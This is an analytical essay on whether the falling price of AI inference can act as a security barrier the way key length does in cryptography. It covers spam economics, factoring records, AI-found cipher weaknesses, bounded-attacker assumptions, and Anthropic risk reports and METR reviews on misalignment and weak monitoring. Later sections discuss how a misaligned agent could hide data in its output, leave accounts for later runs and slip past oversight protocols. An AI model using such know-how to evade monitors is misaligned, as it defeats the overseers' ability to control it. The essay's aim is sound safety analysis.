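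A spammer can avoid most of this cost by having the agent write one email and sending ten million copies. Inference cost therefore discourages only spam in which every message is different, which would be the hardest kind for filters to recognise. If the price of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, even this deterrent disappears in 13 to 19 months, when the 13-fold gap closes. A higher response rate would close the gap sooner.

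Fraud usually earns more per message. If one recipient in 10,000 loses $2,000, each message earns 20 cents on average, 50 times the cost of writing it with Opus 5.5. The fraudster would also pay for follow-up conversations, but only with people who reply.

A puzzle's share of the cost of a web request depends on whether a model reads the page. An agent that reads a 5,000-token page with Opus 5.5 pays 2 cents for the input. Solving a difficulty-5 puzzle in 20 milliseconds, on a processor core that costs perhaps 5 cents an hour, adds about 0.00003 cents. Anubis can't price this agent out, because reading the page already costs tens of thousands of times more than solving the puzzle. A crawler that only stores pages for later training has no inference cost.

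### Stolen accounts and good reputations

These sums don't apply to a thief with stolen inference or to a misaligned agent, since neither pays for its tokens. In Google's worst cases, thieves used $100,000 of inference in a single day, enough to write 25 million different emails with Opus 5.5. As with Storm's hijacked machines, a limit on volume helps, such as a daily cap on messages per account.

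Such a cap is easy to set when honest use is low. If a shop's agent normally answers 200 customers a day, a limit of 1,000 leaves plenty of room and stops the agent from writing to a million strangers. But a newsletter publisher may send as many messages as a spammer, in which case no volume limit can block the spammer without also blocking the publisher. Attackers can also split their work among accounts, as the crawlers did with addresses. A thousand accounts that each send 1,000 messages can reach a million people, and each account will look like an ordinary shop's.

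A provider could apply Liu and Camp's idea by giving new accounts low limits and raising them as an account builds up a clean record. But agents may make it harder to judge who deserves a higher limit. In Liu and Camp's formula, the price that a spammer pays depends on how often the filter recognises his messages:

| Share of messages flagged | Average puzzle per email |
|---|---|
| 99% | 350 seconds |
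| 10% | 272 seconds |
| 5% | 184 seconds |
| 1%, as for honest email | 55 seconds |

The scheme works well unless the filter catches very little spam, because a single flag increases the computation required for each of the next 14 emails. If the filter flags an agent's messages no more often than honest ones because they look normal, the spammer does the same amount of computation per email as everyone else.

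A thief who takes over an established account avoids the computation required of new senders. If a provider gives its most trusted customers the highest limits, their accounts become the most valuable to steal. The provider therefore has to watch for sudden changes in how a trusted account behaves, and lower its limit before the thief can send messages in bulk.

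## Why does attacker cost protect encryption, and does inference cost work the same way?

Proof of work requires the same computation per message from every sender, so a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers also burdens honest senders. Encryption avoids this problem because the honest user holds a secret key. A computer with the key unlocks a file almost instantly, while an attacker without it has to search for the key or find a flaw in the mathematics. Designers can make that search as long as they like. Encryption is the most successful defence based on attacker cost, so it is the standard inference cost would have to meet.

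### One more bit doubles the search

A key for a modern cipher is a string of *k* random bits, so it has 2ᵏ possible values. An attacker who tries them one by one (an exhaustive search) finds the right one after about 2ᵏ⁻¹ trials on average. Cryptographers call *k* the security parameter, which designers raise to make attacks harder. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the honest user's. AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key requires 40 percent more computation from the user and makes an exhaustive search 2¹²⁸ times longer.

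Even a 128-bit key is out of reach of any plausible hardware. Suppose an attacker has a billion chips that each test a trillion keys a second. Together they test 10²¹ keys a second, roughly the number of hashes that all the world's Bitcoin miners compute. The average search would take

2¹²⁷ / 10²¹ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ seconds

or about 5.4 billion years. If a dollar bought 2⁶¹ trials, roughly what a Bitcoin miner gets for it, the search would cost 2⁶⁶ dollars, or $74 quintillion.

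### Some schemes have a much smaller gap

RSA, a form of public-key encryption, lets anyone lock a message with a published key that only the owner of a matching private key can unlock. An attacker can work out the private key by factoring a large number *N* into two primes. The best known method, the general number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.92 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

steps. This is sub-exponential, meaning that it grows much more slowly than 2ᵏ as the key gets longer. RSA therefore needs much longer keys than AES. An 862-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 74-bit AES-style key, according to *New RSA number factored*. Lengthening an RSA key from 896 to 2,048 bits makes factoring about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times harder, a figure that *Is RSA broken?* (2026) also gives. That is 35 doublings for 1,152 extra bits, or one doubling for every 33.

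Ralph Merkle devised a scheme with a smaller gap in 1974, before RSA existed. Alice sends Bob *n* puzzles, each of which takes about *n* steps to solve and hides a number and a secret key. Bob solves one at random and announces its number, so Alice knows which key he has. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle Bob chose and has to solve half of them on average, which takes *n*²/2 steps. With a million puzzles and a microsecond per step, Bob works for one second and the eavesdropper for 5.8 days. But an eavesdropper with 1,000 machines needs only eight minutes. To hold off that eavesdropper for a year, Bob would have to work for about four minutes for each key he agreed with Alice. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody-Ghidary proved in 2009 that no key exchange built only from an ideal hash function can have more than a quadratic gap.

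Password protection relies on an even smaller gap between the defender's work and the attacker's. A well-designed website stores only a hash of each password, so a thief who copies its database has to guess passwords and hash each guess. PBKDF2, scrypt and Argon2 are hash functions designed to make each guess slow. PBKDF2 repeats an ordinary hash thousands of times. Scrypt and Argon2 also need a lot of memory, which reduces the advantage of specialised chips. If a login takes 0.1 seconds of computation, trying the ten million most common passwords on one account takes 11.6 days on the same machine. Doubling the repetitions makes that 23 days but also doubles the computation for every legitimate login.

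The website has to keep raising this setting as hardware improves. The PBKDF2 standard of 2000 recommended at least 1,000 repetitions. By 2023 OWASP, a security non-profit, recommended 600,000 for a common version, an average increase of 32 percent a year.

The table compares what a defender gets for doubling the honest user's work:

| Scheme | What the extra work buys | Attacker's work multiplies by |
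|---|---|---|
| AES | A 256-bit key instead of 128, with work to spare | 2¹²⁸ |
| RSA | A key of about 2,580 bits instead of 2,048 | About 4,000 |
| Merkle's puzzles | Twice as many puzzles, each twice as hard | 4 |
| Password hashing | Twice as many repetitions | 2 |

The RSA row assumes that the honest user's work grows with the cube of the key length.

### How long should a key last?

An attacker can copy an encrypted file today and open it decades later with better computers, so designers have to choose keys for a future date. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul published the best-known method for doing this in 2001. They assumed that a 56-bit key gave adequate protection in 1982, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The key length needed in year *y* is then

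56 + (*y* − 1982)(2/3 + 1/10)

This gives about 70 bits for 2000, 90 for 2026 and 108 for 2050. A 128-bit key would last until about 2076.

For RSA, Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that every 18 months, better algorithms would halve the computation needed for factoring. They calculated that a key of about 1,030 bits would be adequate only until 2002, but nobody had publicly factored even a 1,024-bit key by September 2026. They seem to have been cautious, although an intelligence agency that had broken such a key would probably not announce it.

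An earlier estimate of factoring time was far too high. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, calculated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 volunteers factored a 129-digit number with a method invented after his estimate. Two years later another team used the number field sieve to factor a 130-digit number in a fraction of the computer time, according to PrimePages' *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996).

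### Cheaper labour broke two records in 16 days

The public record for factoring an RSA number had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and on 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one. Both used AI coding agents, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Weis (2026) gives the two prime factors in *RSA-896*, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

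*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs). The work involved no new mathematics. It took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, so it must have used about 1,100 GPUs at once. Renting them would have cost about $720,000 at October's H100 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, but Ivezic says that Weis used idle chips.

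By the formula above, the 896-bit number was only about seven times harder to factor than the 829-bit one. If hardware got 30 percent cheaper each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the same computation became about ten times cheaper between the two records. Factoring the larger number may therefore have been affordable for some time. The obstacle seems to have been finding someone willing to do the tedious, specialised programming, and agents made that labour cheap. Key-length forecasts account for faster computers and better algorithms, but usually not the wages of the people who make an attack work.

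By the same formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times harder than factoring Weis's and would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or $22 million at the same rental rate. Ivezic reports Weis's view that many organisations with large fleets of GPUs can now break such keys. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about a trillion GPU-years. Cheap labour can remove a few bits of security, but breaking a 2,048-bit key would still require better mathematics.

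### AI models have also found better mathematics

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, including one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US government standard. CyberScoop reports that the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so the keys would have to be twice as long to restore it. Defenders could make the attack require more computation by lengthening the keys, but Anthropic said this would remove much of what made HAWK attractive.

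The other attack made little difference to AES. It avoids having to guess among 256 possibilities, or eight bits, but it covers only seven of the ten rounds and still needs an impractical amount of data, according to The Hacker News (2026).

A more serious discovery followed in December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They are withholding the methods, but say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the new post-quantum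 standards are unaffected.

Outsiders have had to guess which systems are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect many internet connections, are broken or much weaker than expected. The best publicly known attack on a good curve of this size takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The advisory tells operators to look for these curves but still accepts RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the agency already recommended those two alternatives before the discovery. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI models have made no progress on factoring. But Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and who advised people to assume that RSA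 is affected too.

If Valsorda is right, an estimate that cryptographers had trusted for decades suddenly dropped by an unknown number of bits. Elliptic curves show that even the best-tested cost estimates can fail, and that spending inference on research can make them fail sooner. Unlike an attack, that research only has to be paid for once, because everyone who learns a better method can use it.

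A result can also be important in theory without helping any real attacker. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that using the algorithm on the smallest standard keys would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks require less computation. The new algorithm does show that scaling up these lattices in one way adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. Current standards instead get stronger by adding more lattice components of the same size.

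In October, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast certain logic problems become harder as they grow, but this had even less practical effect. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables.

When a scheme fails, its users have to switch to another. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to switch algorithms matters more than faith in any one algorithm. Switching is much slower than adding bits to a key. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

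### Inference cost lacks what makes encryption strong

Encryption works as a cost barrier because it has three properties:

- Experts have a well-tested estimate of the least that an attack can cost.
- The defender can raise that cost cheaply.
- The gap between the honest user's work and the attacker's grows as both gain computing power.

None of these is guaranteed, as the past few months have shown, but inference cost does much worse on all three.

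The published price of an agent's attack is what one attempt happened to cost, and the minimum may be far lower. In the earlier example, changing only the agent program cut the cost of a job from $1.86 to $0.08, a difference of 4.5 bits, and a new model can lower it further. By contrast, mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years, according to SMBlog.

Cryptographers can also often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would solve a particular mathematical problem, as Hurst explains. They don't know for certain how hard that problem is, but they know which problem to study. No such proof exists for breaking into a company, where the attacker may find an unpatched server or an employee who reuses passwords.

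The closest equivalent to a tested minimum is AISI's finding that, as of July, no model had taken over The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. This figure comes from a handful of models on one simulated network, and it would be out of date as soon as a better model succeeded with fewer tokens. Testers could make such figures more useful by following CIRG's recommendation to AI companies about cryptography, which is to report what they tried, what resisted and how much effort they spent on each attempt. Readers can learn more about a defence from a failed attack when they know that it used 100 million tokens and not 1 million.

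Raising the price of inference raises it for honest customers as well as attackers. To make attacks 1,024 times more expensive, the equivalent of adding ten bits to a key, a provider would have to charge $20,480 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5 instead of $20. The hypothetical 50-step job would then cost an honest customer about $1,800 instead of $1.76. Adding ten bits to an AES-style key would cost honest users almost nothing.

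Password hashing also raises computing costs for both sides, but it works because a customer needs one hash to log in, while a thief needs millions to guess passwords. But the most expensive coding sessions in Zhu and colleagues' data show that honest agents often use as many tokens as hostile ones.

Faster computers widen the gap between defender and attacker in encryption, but not in password hashing or inference. If everyone's computers become twice as fast, an RSA user can choose a longer key without waiting any longer, and factoring it becomes about 4,000 times harder. The attacker's computers are only twice as fast, so he falls about 2,000 times further behind. With password hashing, the website doubles the repetitions, and cracking a password takes the attacker as long as before. If the price of inference halves, an attacker can buy twice as many tokens. The defender can too, but he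 gains only if he finds a good use for them.

### A price that falls tenfold loses 3.3 bits

The comparison is easier if we express prices in bits. If an attack costs *C* and the attacker can pay *W*, the barrier is log₂(*C*/*W*) bits high. When the price falls by a factor of *r* each year, the barrier loses log₂ *r* bits a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly fall in inference prices at a factor of 5 to 10, which removes 2.3 to 3.3 bits a year.

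The table shows how long different barriers would last at those rates. The two key searches assume that a dollar buys 2⁶¹ trials today.

| Barrier | Attacker can pay | Height in bits | Lasts at 5 times a year | Lasts at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 attack | $100 | 3.3 | 17 months | 12 months |
| $1 million attack | $1,000 | 10 | 4.3 years | 3 years |
| Search for a 128-bit key | $1 billion | 36 | 16 years | 11 years |
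| Search for a 256-bit key | $1 billion | 164 | 71 years | 49 years |

Much of the fall in inference prices comes from better models and algorithms, which don't make it cheaper to test an encryption key. If the cost of searching for a key fell as fast as the cost of inference, a 128-bit key would eventually become affordable to break. If only the hardware gets cheaper, by 30 percent a year, the key loses the equivalent of half a bit a year and lasts about 70 years.

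The defender can also replace a 128-bit key with a 256-bit one long before that, for 40 percent more computation. Changing the key doesn't protect a file that someone has already copied, so designers choose keys that should last decades longer than needed. A defender who relies on a $1,000 price barrier has no such margin and no cheap way to add one.

### When defences come closer to encryption

The analogy is much stronger when defenders make the attack harder instead of relying on the price of tokens. In the earlier model of the search for software flaws, if each run has a chance *s* of finding a flaw, the flaw survives the defender's *D* runs with probability (1 − *s*)ᴰ. The attacker's chance of success can't exceed this, however many tokens he buys. If *s* is 1%, every 69 runs halve the chance that the flaw survives, and after 690 runs that chance is below one in 1,000. At $425 a run,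 each halving costs about $29,000, which is far more than an extra key bit costs, but a company that makes a popular browser can afford it.

Cheaper inference can even favour the defender here. Suppose one run in 1,000 finds a flaw and both sides make the same number of runs, with the defender going first:

| Runs by each side | Attacker gets the flaw |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 23% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% |

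More runs help the attacker at first, because the defender is still likely to miss a flaw that the attacker then finds. Eventually the defender almost always finds it, but by then flaws that are ten times harder to find are at their most dangerous. Software with a limited number of flaws should become safer as both sides search harder, but programmers add new flaws whenever they add code. The figures also assume that runs are independent.

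Defenders can do better by removing a class of bugs entirely. Many websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, which let attackers insert their own commands. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. This takes a few lines of code, and where programmers do it correctly, an attacker won't find this flaw no matter how many tokens they use.

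Memory-safe programming languages do something similar for errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. Google reported in 2024 that these errors' share of Android's vulnerabilities had fallen from 76 to 24 percent in five years, as its programmers wrote more new code in these languages. Rewriting old code costs much more than changing a few lines, but the cost doesn't rise with the number of attacks.

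These defences protect only the routes they close. If an attacker has several ways in, with costs *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, the price of the attack is

*C* = min(*C*₁, *C*₂, …)

and making one route 2¹²⁸ times more expensive achieves nothing if a cheaper one stays open. Encryption has the same weakness. The thief who used METR's API key had no need to guess it or break any cipher, because he could copy it from a badly secured server.

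## Should safeguards assume a bounded or an unbounded attacker?

Anyone who designs a safeguard, whether a cipher or a limit on an AI agent, has to decide what the attacker can't do or doesn't have. A bounded attacker has limited computation, money, time or attempts, with the limit stated by the designer. An unbounded attacker has unlimited computation but may still lack other things, such as a secret key or a second guess.

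### Secrets that no amount of computation can find

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof that a cipher called the one-time pad withstands unlimited computation. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the PIN 4071, and they already share four random digits, 8365. She adds the two numbers digit by digit, drops any tens, and sends 2336. An eavesdropper who tries all 10,000 possible keys gets all 10,000 possible PINs, once each, and has no way to tell which is right. For every message *m* and encrypted text *c*,

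P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*)

so seeing the encrypted text doesn't change the odds of any message.

Shannon also proved that this protection requires a key at least as long as everything it encrypts, if any message is possible. The key must also be used only once. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

Ordinary encryption uses one short key for a lot of text, so it protects only against a bounded attacker. Someone with unlimited computation could try every possible 128-bit key on an encrypted email. Nearly all the results would be gibberish, and the readable one would be the email.

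Complexity theorists have shown how a weak computer, the verifier, can check the claims of an unboundedly strong one, the prover. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced these interactive proofs in 1985. For example, a prover might claim that two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier can't work this out alone, but it can secretly pick one of the networks at random, shuffle the labels, and ask the prover which one it picked. The prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the prover is right only half the time. A false claim has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

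In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on others' work, proved that interactive proofs work for any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. In the network example, computation doesn't help the prover cheat because it can't reveal the verifier's random choice, and it doesn't help the eavesdropper on Alice and Bob for a similar reason.

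In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a description of it. Designers who follow this principle assume that the attacker knows everything except the key, but they still have to decide how much computing power to assume the attacker has. An operator who applied the principle to an AI agent would assume that the agent had read all the company's security manuals. The operator could still, for example, keep secret which of today's runs a person will review by choosing those runs at random after they have all ended.

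### What an attacker can run out of

"Effort" covers several resources, and a defender can limit only some of them. The operator of an agent has far more control than a company facing an outsider who runs his own model:

| Resource | Operator limiting its own agent | Company limiting an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Yes, with a token budget | No, if he runs an open-weight model |
| Money | Yes, unless the agent finds another source | No |
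| Attempts | Yes, for each tool | Only on the company's own systems |
| Time | Yes, by ending the run | Partly, by changing passwords and fixing flaws |
| Information | Partly, through access rights | Partly, by guarding its secrets |
| Number of copies | Yes, on its own account | No |

Inference prices affect the outsider's computation, money and number of copies, which are the three resources the company can't limit.

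An attacker can also substitute one resource for another. A thousand agents working for an hour can do a thousand hours of searching, if the search can be split evenly among them. Money can buy information, such as an employee's password. A limit on one resource therefore helps only if the attacker can't make up for it with other resources.

### Three tries at a PIN

A bank card shows how well a limit on attempts can work. The card has a random four-digit PIN and blocks itself after three wrong guesses, so a thief has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting in, however much computing power he has.

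Suppose instead that he steals a hash of the same PIN from a badly designed database. He can hash all 10,000 possibilities on his own computer until one matches, with no limit on failed attempts. The small free virtual machine in Ormandy's calculation about Anubis would need five milliseconds to try them all. A deliberately slow hash that takes 0.1 seconds to compute would delay him by at most 17 minutes.

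Security engineers call the first attack online guessing and the second offline guessing. A limit on attempts works only if every guess has to pass through the counter. Bank cards and modern phones therefore check the PIN using a secret locked inside a chip that counts failed attempts.

Even then, the thief can improve his odds with information. People choose memorable PINs, and many wallets contain the owner's date of birth. Joseph Bonneau and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a competent thief who guesses from the birthday could use a bank card from one in every 11 to 18 stolen wallets. If PINs were random, three tries would work on about one card in 3,300. Stealing more cards also improves the odds. A gang with 10,000 cards and three tries at each has a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one, even if every PIN is random.

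More generally, if no single attempt can succeed with a probability above *p*, then *n* attempts succeed with a probability of at most

*np*

whether or not the attempts are independent. For a random PIN, *p* is 1 in 10,000 because the attacker can't work out the number by thinking.

Breaking into software is often different, because an agent can find a flaw in its own copy of a program and rehearse the attack there. It may then succeed on its first real attempt, in which case *p* is close to 1 and a limit of three attempts does little to stop it. The limit is more useful when the agent needs information it can get only from the defender's system, such as the layout of a private network or a password stored there.

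### The case for assuming the worst

An operator that oversees an AI agent needs a protocol, a set of rules for what the agent may access, which of its actions someone checks, and when it must stop. Should the designer assume that the agent can defeat every check that relies on its limits?

A protocol that is secure against an unbounded attacker doesn't depend on a forecast of prices. It also stays secure when new weaknesses are discovered, which happens with less warning than price changes. For example, the NSA's December warning about weaknesses in cryptography left companies that relied on an estimate of the attacker's work unsure whether that estimate still held, while anyone using a one-time pad correctly had no such estimate to check.

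AI capabilities are even harder to forecast. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who studies AI risk, doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even for the next few months. Her reason is that AI systems might suddenly start improving themselves much faster. The same doubt applies to any safeguard that relies on agents staying below some level of ability.

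Some limits on agents hold however intelligent the agent is. Suppose an agent approves or rejects 1,000 invoices, and outsiders see nothing of its work except those 1,000 answers. Each answer carries at most one bit, so together they can leak at most 1,000 bits, which is enough for seven 128-bit keys but not eight.

Such limits rule out most of the work that people want agents to do. A coding agent that writes 500 tokens in one step produces about 2,000 characters, which could hide up to 125 such keys at one byte per character. Cutting that output to one bit would leave no room for the code. The one-time pad is rarely used for a similar reason. A company that sends a terabyte of data every day would need to deliver a terabyte of fresh random digits to the recipient in advance each day.

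Interactive proofs don't solve the problem either, because they only work for claims in precise mathematical form. Programmers can state and prove some claims about software this way, for example that a sorting program always returns its input in order. But nobody knows how to put a claim like "This change won't harm our customers" in that form.

Even a proof of security against unlimited computation depends on other assumptions. Shannon's proof that the one-time pad is unbreakable requires each key to be random and used only once. Soviet agencies reused pads in the 1940s, so the proof didn't apply to the messages encrypted with them.

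### The case for a stated limit

Nearly all the cryptography in daily use assumes a bounded attacker, and it has protected banks and private messages for decades. No real attacker has unlimited computation, and systems designed on that basis are much more convenient.

Interactive proofs show how much a designer can gain by assuming a bounded attacker. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed that a verifier can check a claim through a few messages far shorter than the proof, as long as the prover can't break a certain kind of hash function. Some blockchains now use methods based on this idea to check thousands of payments at once. Complexity theorists have good reason to think that proofs this short can't exist in general if the prover is unbounded.

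A company that assumes its coding agent is a bounded attacker can let the agent write code if its tests show that today's models can't hide anything harmful from its reviewers. It can repeat the test on every new model.

But a test may not find the limit of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Mythos 5, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR concluded that the tasks were too easy to provide a bound. It still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models. That trend is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump in ability.

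Larger budgets make it harder to find the limit of a model's ability. AISI points out that if a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on its ability. In AISI's analysis, agents needed thousands of tokens for tasks that take a person a minute, millions for tasks that take an hour and billions for tasks that take a week. A tester trying to rule out a harm that takes a week of skilled work therefore has to pay for billions of tokens per attempt. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, and made progress that no earlier model had.

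A bounded claim based on a fortnight of such testing deserves much less trust than one about AES, which has survived decades of attacks.

### Unlimited thinking, limited attempts

A designer can combine the two assumptions by assuming the attacker has unlimited computation but limiting its attempts, access and time. Bank cards work this way. The approach especially suits an operator running its own agent, because the operator controls all three limits.

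Suppose a shop's agent can refund customers. The payment system refuses any refund above $50 and any refund after the 200th each day, so the agent can't give away more than $10,000 a day, even if it spends a month planning a fraud. This limit still holds if tokens get cheaper, and the shop doesn't need to know which model the agent runs on.

The limits also burden honest users. A customer owed a $60 refund has to wait for a person to approve it. Strict limits on attempts can let anyone lock out all of a company's customers by entering three wrong passwords for each account.

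Assuming unlimited thinking creates a deeper problem, because an attacker with literally unlimited computation could forge digital signatures. The payment system usually relies on a signature to check that an instruction to raise the limit really came from the manager. Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter devised authentication codes around 1980 that withstand even this attacker, but both sides have to share secret random bits in advance and use some of them up with each message. Most designers would assume instead that the agent has unlimited inference but can't break standard cryptography. That still assumes a bounded attacker, but the bound is much better tested than a limit on inference.

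The limits also have to cover everything the agent can reach and carry over between runs, because one run can leave accounts for another to use, as in AISI's incident. If a single attempt can cause the harm, such as deleting a database, the operator still has to remove the agent's access.

This approach protects less against outsiders. A company can count logins to its own website, but not attacks on a downloaded copy of its software or attempts to crack a stolen file. It can protect the file with encryption, but it has to search the software for flaws itself and then make a bounded claim about how well the software resists attack.

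### Low risk because the models aren't good enough yet

AI companies already claim that their own models are bounded, though usually by skill rather than money. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its intentions was low. The first of the eight main claims in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The later claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how well Anthropic's safeguards would limit the harm.

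In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

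The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues might have trusted the safeguards more, or less, if they could have tested them.

If the conclusion depends mainly on limited capabilities, it can't carry over to a much more capable model, even if Anthropic keeps every safeguard in place. Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities with scale among the limitations of its argument. Token prices hardly matter here, because a misaligned agent inside Anthropic would be using Anthropic's own computing power.

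In an earlier review, in October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and that agreement also rested partly on what Opus 4 couldn't do. Anthropic had argued that its assessment would apply to some future models too, within a specified scope. That is reasonable only while those models stay close to the tested ones in ability.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on extensive non-public data and suggests that the margin may already have been thin. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low in this area as well, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A company can therefore be right that the present risk is low and still misjudge how much margin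 remains.

A risk assessment can also reach the right conclusion without showing adequate reasons for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". Without the supporting reasons, readers can't tell when such a conclusion no longer holds.

### Putting a date and a budget on the claim

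Cotra complains that AI companies' claims about safety are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. A bounded claim can be much more precise. An example would be that, in December 2026, an attacker with $10,000 of inference, 30 days, the best available open-weight model and no inside information has less than a 10 percent chance of taking over a particular network. The claim could also be set to expire in a year.

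Some evaluators already date their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues for regular assessments of a whole company instead of a single assessment when a model comes out. Regular assessments suit conclusions that go out of date even if the company releases nothing.

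The expiry date affects how much the tester has to spend today. If inference prices fall by a factor of *r* each year, an attacker with a budget *W* can afford after *t* years what now costs

*W* × *r*ᵗ

To claim that a network will resist a $10,000 attacker for a year while prices fall tenfold, the tester therefore has to attack it with $100,000 today. The budgets for other rates and periods are:

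| Prices fall each year by | Claim lasts 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $22,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 times | $32,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 31 times | $56,000 | $310,000 | $9.6 million |

The attacker's budget should be measured by the list price of the inference he uses, not by what he pays for it. A criminal who buys stolen access at a 90 percent discount gets $100,000 of inference for $10,000, so a claim that a safeguard will withstand him for a year needs a test that uses $1 million of inference at list price.

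At $85 per run of 100 million tokens, which is what AISI paid on Opus, $100,000 buys 1,176 runs. That sounds like a lot of evidence, but the whole set represents only one attack by one well-funded attacker. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a success rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After one failed attack, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the attacker's chance of success is below 95 percent. After ten failures, that limit falls to 26 percent. Getting it below 10 percent takes 29 failures, which cost $2.9 million, and getting it below 1 percent takes 299 failures and about $30 million. Few companies will pay that to test one network, so most will have to extrapolate from attacks with smaller budgets. AISI is developing methods to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs.

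Extrapolation needs results at several budgets. Here are two invented networks that look equally secure to anyone who tests them only with $1,000:

| Attacker's budget | Success against network A | Success against network B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 4% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| $10,000 | 5% | 18% |
| $100,000 | 5% | 31% |

If token prices fall tenfold a year, each attacker moves down one row every year. The $1,000 attacker's chance of success against network A stays at 5 percent, but against network B it rises to 18 percent after one year and 31 percent after two, so the claim about B becomes outdated even if only token prices change.

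AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the amounts beyond which more spending no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. A budget of $1,000 may be enough for network A, but even $100,000 is too little for network B. In earlier work with Irregular, AISI asked testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time so that readers can distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that ran out of budget.

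A flat curve applies only to the models tested. Next year's model might take over network A for $50, no matter how much the tester spent on this year's. An older model may also succeed where the newest fails, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks. The tester should try several models, and the claim should expire early if a much stronger one appears.

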